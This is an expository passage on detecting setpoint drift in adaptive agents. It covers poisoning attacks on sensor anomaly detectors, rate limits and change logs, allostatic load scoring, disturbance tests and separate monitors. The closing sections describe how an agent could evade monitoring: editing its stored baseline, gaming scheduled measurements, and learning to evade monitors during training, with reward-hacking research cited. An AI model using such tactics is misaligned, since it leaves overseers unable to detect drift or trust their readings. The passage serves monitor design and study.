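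The attacker controls a sensor, knows everything about the detector and wants it to accept a particular false reading. In the simpler of two methods, the attacker tries a reading halfway between the normal one and the false one. If that would raise an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step. Otherwise the detector learns from the altered reading, and the attacker takes the next step from there.

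This worked much less well than one might expect from the arithmetic above. On artificial wave signals with an amplitude of 1, the attacker could get the detector to accept distortions of up to 0.4, but reaching that limit took more poisoned samples than there were original training samples. Kravchik and Shabtai then used recordings from a small-scale water treatment plant and chose ten attacks that falsified sensor readings, for example to make a tank overflow. Poisoning could not hide any of them at full size. Four went undetected after the researchers shrank them, but one of those was then too small to raise an alarm even without poisoning. Adding two related sensors to the detector stopped three of the four, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the other.

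This is encouraging for plant operators, but a drifting setpoint is harder to detect. The attacker had to fool the detector without causing false alarms on normal data, and the related sensors contradicted the false one. When an agent's setpoint drifts, there may be no more normal data, and the related sensors agree with each other because an animal with a lower setpoint actually eats and stores less.

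A fixed baseline can also miss slow change if the change is small compared with ordinary variation. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Zhe Hong trained agents to move four kinds of simulated robot and gave each a world model, a neural network that predicts its next sensor readings. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a steadily growing offset to the velocity readings for the remaining 700 steps. Three types of detector checked for unusual prediction errors, all using the 300 normal steps as a fixed baseline. Despite its title, the study therefore doesn't test a detector whose baseline adapts to drift.

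As the drift got faster, detection jumped from almost no episodes to almost all of them. For a two-legged running robot, the jump came at a drift rate between 0.0003 and 0.004 per step, depending on how strictly Hong set one of the detectors. At those rates, the offset reached between 0.2 and 2.8 by the end of the episode. Since the baseline was fixed and the offset kept growing, a longer episode might have revealed slower drifts. A larger world model made more accurate predictions but didn't improve detection, because the detector measured each error relative to the normal variation in the model's errors, which also shrank.

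Hong also found that no detector caught an offset that rose and fell in a regular wave, and concluded that the prediction errors carry no information about such drift. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the wave never exceeded the chosen intensity, while the steady drift grew to 700 times it. In Hong's direct comparison at an intensity of 0.01, the wave peaked at 0.01 and the steady offset reached 7. Hong argues that positive and negative offsets cancel out, but they would not cancel in the squared errors that the detectors used. The result also matters less for setpoints, because a setpoint that keeps returning to its original value has not changed permanently.

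With a drift of 0.05 per step, a one-legged hopping robot fell over after 25 steps on average, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. The robot was unstable to begin with and fell in about half of the episodes even with almost no drift. Still, where a small shift can do serious harm, detecting it afterwards may be too late.

### Limiting and logging changes

A designer can limit how fast and how far a setpoint moves. Control engineers do this with a reference governor. *Reference Governor-Based Fault-Tolerant Constrained Control* (Hosseinzadeh, Kolmanovsky and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a unit added to an existing controller that changes the requested setpoint whenever following the request would break a safety limit. If the permitted range for the animal's setpoint were 0.6 to 0.8 and the requested setpoint were 0.4, the governor would send the controller 0.6.

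A limit on the setpoint's speed gives an observer time to detect drift, because the setpoint can move between inspections by at most the limit multiplied by the number of steps between them. With a limit of 0.0001 per step and an inspection every 500 steps, it can move by at most 0.05 between inspections. The limit is not enough by itself, because the setpoint could still fall by 0.5 in 5,000 steps.

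A speed limit also makes the ordinary deviation monitor less useful. The alarm in the earlier drift example goes off only when a setpoint moves by at least 0.005 a step. A limit of 0.004 prevents the sudden jumps that would have triggered it and leaves only drifts too slow for it to detect. Designers who add a speed limit should also limit how far the setpoint can move in total from its original value.

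That distance has to be measured from a fixed value. If an inspector approves each change of up to 0.05 and measures the next one from the newly approved value, ten approved changes can move the setpoint by 0.5.

A single reading shows where a setpoint is now, and a log of every change also shows how much it has moved. If a setpoint falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and climbs back, its net movement is zero but its total movement is 0.4. For a language-model agent, the equivalent would be a record of each edit to its instructions and each summary that replaced part of its history. Such a record would have shown that Chen's rules were missing as soon as the summary left them out.

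*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes a log of this kind for a whole AI system. The system's five modules (exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation) compete for computing resources, and a table of learned weights determines how strongly each module helps or restrains the others. People would watch the weights and the division of resources instead of judging individual outputs. Weights that moved far from their initial values "without clear task justification" would count as a drift warning. If the rules module's share of resources stayed near zero, the system would be losing its internal restraint.

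Chai's proposal is untested. It also depends largely on someone deciding which weight changes the system's tasks justify, because Chai expects the weights to change as the system adapts to those tasks.

Limits on setpoint movement can also block useful changes. In Khan and Lowe's simulation, the agent whose setpoint rose from 0.70 to 0.81 survived more than twice as long as a similar agent with a fixed setpoint. A limit of 0.05 would have blocked more than half of that rise.

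### Measuring effort

An agent can also stay at its original setpoint while the effort needed to stay there increases. An observer cannot detect this from a stored target or a log of setpoint changes, and so has to measure the effort.

Suppose the animal must spend 0.1 units of energy per step for each unit it stores, perhaps because a larger reserve is heavier to carry. When its energy is at a setpoint of 0.7, it spends 0.07 per step. If the setpoint rises to 0.9 and its energy follows, it spends 0.09. The error is zero in both cases, but effort has risen by more than a quarter.

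Harsher surroundings could have the same effect. The table compares four animals, all with an error of zero.

| | Original state | Raised setpoint | Harsher environment | Lower setpoint and harsher environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint and energy | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Upkeep per unit stored | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.129 | 0.14 |
| Effort per step | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

An observer who measures only effort can't tell the second animal from the third, and misses the change in the fourth, whose lower setpoint exactly offsets its higher upkeep per unit. Measuring energy as well solves both problems, because dividing effort by energy gives the upkeep per unit. But comparing energy with the original target is enough to reveal the shifts in the second and fourth animals. Measuring effort helps most with the third animal, whose energy and setpoint are unchanged and only its upkeep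 has grown.

A fall in effort can indicate a moved setpoint, just as a rise can. If the setpoint drops to 0.5 and the surroundings stay the same, effort falls to 0.05, and a monitor that detects only increased effort will miss the change. An observer also has to know which resource to measure. For example, glucose readings would not have shown that the insulin-resistant patients were producing twice as much insulin.

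### Allostatic load

Health researchers have tried to measure allostatic load, the long-term wear that regulation causes, across the whole body. *Price of adaptation* (1997) defined a score for it using data from the MacArthur studies of successful aging, which followed older Americans over several years. The score counts how many of ten markers put a person in the riskiest quarter of the group.

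*Self-perceived stress reactivity is an indicator of psychosocial impairment at the workplace* lists the original ten:

- systolic and diastolic blood pressure
- waist-hip ratio
- total cholesterol and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), the form of cholesterol for which low levels are the risky ones
- glycosylated haemoglobin (HbA1c), which reflects average blood glucose over recent months
- the adrenal hormone DHEA-S
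- cortisol, adrenaline and noradrenaline in urine collected overnight

In the 1997 study, people with higher scores had poorer mental and physical functioning, declined more and were more likely to develop cardiovascular disease. *Allostatic load as a marker of cumulative biological risk* (2001) followed 1,189 men and women aged 70 to 79 for seven years. Higher scores at the start predicted death and mental and physical decline, but were only marginally linked to new cardiovascular disease. The full score predicted death and physical decline better than the four stress-hormone markers alone or the six mainly metabolic markers alone.

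*Allostatic Load and Mortality* (2022) reviewed 17 studies, and in every one, people with high allostatic load had a higher risk of death. *Allostatic load and subsequent all-cause mortality* reports that Karlamangla and colleagues found a higher risk of death among people whose load had increased.

It is less clear what the score measures, because it combines two kinds of marker. Some, such as the stress hormones, roughly indicate how hard the body is working. Others, such as blood pressure and HbA1c, show the level of something the body regulates. A high score can therefore mean that a person's body is working hard to hold its original setpoints, that it has settled at new ones, or that it is failing to hold them.

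The scoring rule also includes a relearned baseline. If a quarter of the group falls in the risky category for each marker, the average score across ten markers is always 2.5. If everyone's blood pressure rose by 10 mmHg over a decade and researchers recalculated the cut-offs from the new data, no one's score would change. Keeping the original cut-offs would avoid this.

Researchers haven't agreed on how to calculate the allostatic load score. Duong, Bingham and colleagues (2016), in *Variation in the Calculation of Allostatic Load Score*, compared 21 analyses of data from the same US health survey and found no consensus on the markers or the cut-offs. The usual count also gives every marker equal weight. *Allostatic load scoring using item response theory* tests an alternative on 3,751 people. It adapts a method from exam scoring to weight each marker by how well it distinguishes people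 with high load from people with low load.

*Towards a consensus definition of allostatic load* (2023) tried to settle which markers to use, with data on 67,126 people from 13 studies. An index of five markers (HDL, HbA1c, resting heart rate, waist-to-height ratio and the inflammation marker C-reactive protein) predicted death at least as well as more elaborate sets. But the index contains no stress hormones, and *Allostatic load index across the psychosis spectrum* argues that leaving out markers of the main stress-hormone system weakens the link to stress as a cause. The index may therefore not be the best measure of effort, even if it predicts death well.

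A deeper criticism, made by Ellis and Del Giudice (2014) in *Beyond allostatic load*, is that models of load trace bad outcomes to harmful experiences but have no theory of why it might be adaptive for people to differ. In a dangerous environment, a strong stress response may be the best available option, even if it harms health later. Effort measures, like stored targets, can therefore detect a change without showing whether it was worth making.

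*The energetic cost of allostasis and allostatic load* (2022) defines allostatic load as the additional energy the body needs to support allostasis and its responses to stress. Measuring that energy would track the animal's upkeep more directly than counting risk markers, although energy use also rises for ordinary reasons such as exercise.

### Disturbing the variable

The measurements so far require only watching the agent. An experimenter can learn more by pushing the variable away from its present level and seeing where it goes.

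The control theorist William Powers developed the test for the controlled variable. The observer guesses which variable an agent controls and works out how far a disturbance would move it if the agent did nothing. If the variable moves much less than that, or moves and comes back, the observer looks for the action that opposed the disturbance. This step is needed because some variables return without any control, as body weight did in the earlier example of the man with a fixed diet.

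An observer can run the test without access to a stored setpoint. If both animals are offered food, the hungry one eats until it reaches 0.7 and the one with the moved setpoint does not eat. Physiologists mapped the baroreflex in a similar way, and the unannounced cut in cocaine dose was a disturbance used to find where rats' setpoints lay within the cycle.

*Interoceptive machine framework* proposes disturbance tests for artificial agents that regulate internal variables. Researchers would expose the agent to spikes in motor load, noisy sensors or a shortage of resources, then measure how fast its internal variables recover and how much they vary. These measurements alone can't show whether a setpoint has moved, because an agent whose setpoint has drifted from 0.7 to 0.4 can recover just as quickly as before, with just as little variation. The observer also has to record the level to which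 the variable returns and compare it with the original level.

The test can itself move the setpoint. In the earlier model of a setpoint that moves toward the animal's state, with $k = 0.09$ and $h = 0.01$, each loss of 0.2 lowered the setpoint by 0.02. An observer who removes 0.2 of energy lowers it by the same amount. If the setpoint was 0.70 before the test, the observer correctly finds that it is now 0.68. Ten such tests would lower it from 0.70 to 0.5.

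An equal push in the other direction undoes the damage. Adding 0.2 at this point raises the energy from 0.68 to 0.88, and the two then meet at 0.70. The reason is that the quantity $ks + hx$ doesn't change while the animal recovers:

$$k s' + h x' = -kh(s-x) + hk(s-x) = 0.$$

Only the observer's pushes change the setpoint. Each push shifts it by $h$ times the size of the push, with removals counting as negative. If the pushes add up to zero, the setpoint ends where it began, whatever their order or timing.

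This works only if the setpoint moves equally easily in both directions. If a surplus moved it half as far as an equal deficit, the upward push would restore only about 0.01, and each pair of pushes would lower the setpoint by about 0.01. Pushing both ways is still useful, because any shift that remains after a balanced pair reveals the asymmetry.

The observer can also use the single push to measure $h$, how readily error moves the setpoint. The error shrinks by 10% a step, so $k + h = 0.1$. The animal fails to recover 0.02 of the 0.2 it lost, or one tenth, so $h$ is one tenth of 0.1, or 0.01. With this value and the running total of errors from the earlier section, the observer can estimate how far the setpoint has moved, as long as only error moves it.

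The readings have to be precise enough to show a difference of 0.02. The error falls to 1% of its starting size within about 44 steps, so the observer can read the new level then. If the setpoint also has a weak pull towards its baseline, the animal's level will slowly climb back to 0.7 over the following thousands of steps, and an observer who took the first reading that late would miss the shift.

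An observer can also disturb the setpoint instead of the variable. In a related technique called active fault detection, engineers choose inputs that reveal faults instead of waiting for them to become obvious. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues use their reference governor for this. Their system includes a model of the fault-free aircraft and a model for each possible fault. The governor selects a sequence of setpoints, within the safety limits, for which the models predict clearly different responses. An estimator then selects the model that best fits the aircraft's response. They tested the scheme on a simulated Boeing 747 with a damaged tail fin. The aircraft can't respond to new commands while each sequence runs.

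An observer might order a rise in the simulated animal's setpoint from 0.70 to 0.75 and check whether its energy rises by 0.05. That would confirm that the setpoint still responds to orders, but not that it is at the ordered level. If an internal fault subtracts 0.2 from every order, energy still rises by 0.05, but from 0.50 to 0.55. Menon and colleagues did something similar with language-model agents when they rewrote the system prompt halfway through a run. Some agents kept pursuing the old goal, which rereading the prompt would not have revealed.

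Disturbance tests can be risky or expensive. Removing 0.2 of energy is harmless to an animal whose energy is at 0.7 but could kill one at 0.2. An agent that learns when the tests come can prepare for them, so the observer measures its preparations instead of its usual regulation. Irregular timing makes the tests harder to prepare for.

### Outside standards and separate monitors

All of these methods need a reference that stays fixed when the agent changes. *Interoceptive machine framework* recommends tying an agent's internal variables to outside standards, such as safety rules and task specifications. It also recommends limiting the strength of internal drives, separating the variables used for monitoring from the policies that choose actions, and auditing the agent regularly. These proposals address the concern that an agent may learn to improve its internal signals at the expense of its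 task.

An external standard can reveal a moved setpoint even when the baseline has drifted with it. For example, a designer could require a delivery robot to keep enough charge to reach the nearest charging station. If the robot's battery setpoint fell too low to meet this requirement, an observer could detect the violation without knowing the earlier setpoint. The rule also adapts to the robot's location, requiring more charge when the nearest station is farther away. But it covers only what its designer thought to specify, and a setpoint can move a long way without breaking it.

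Monitoring is hard to separate from action in this framework, which counts a variable as interoceptive only if it influences what the agent does. A variable that is only recorded is passive telemetry. The agent's own energy reading influences its actions, so it can't serve as a separate monitor. The observer needs a second sensor that plays no part in the agent's decisions.

A second sensor would also catch faults in the first. If the animal's own energy sensor reads 0.2 too high, the animal will hold its true energy at 0.5 while its reading and setpoint both stay at 0.7. An independent measurement of energy would reveal this error at once, but a log of the setpoint would not, because the setpoint hasn't moved. No one has yet tested any of these recommendations as a way to detect setpoint drift.

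### Hidden setpoints, linked variables and unreliable records

Some agents, such as the controllers that evolved in Shkolnikov's virtual Petri dish, have no setpoint that anyone could read, limit or log. An observer could still move the simulated body and see which of the two sources it returned to. But where a setpoint is only implied by the balance of several processes, a change in any one of them can change the level to which a variable returns. The test would show that the balance had shifted, but not which process was responsible.

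In an agent with many variables, small shifts can also add up without being detected. Suppose an agent has ten setpoints, each with a tolerance of 0.1, and each moves by 0.09. Checking them one at a time detects no drift, although the combined straight-line distance from the original settings is $0.09\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.28. The allostatic load score has the same weakness. A person just below the cut-off on all ten markers scores zero, while someone well above it on one marker and healthy on the rest scores one.

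Disturbance tests can also mislead when an agent regulates the total of two stores instead of each one separately. For example, an agent might keep its energy and water at a combined 1.3. If an observer removes 0.2 of energy, the agent may restore the total by drinking. Energy stays down, so the observer might conclude that the agent doesn't regulate energy. Measuring both stores would reveal the pattern, but the observer would first have to suspect a link between them.

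Finally, the agent may be able to edit the stored original and make any setpoint look unchanged. Keeping a copy out of its reach prevents that but doesn't protect the measurements, because the agent can affect what the sensors measure. An agent rewarded for good readings could learn to eat just before each scheduled measurement and let its energy fall in between. Measuring at random times would prevent this, but training an agent against any monitor can teach it other ways to evade detection. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), realistic monitors reduced cheating less than simulated monitors that the model could not learn to evade, even when both started out equally accurate.
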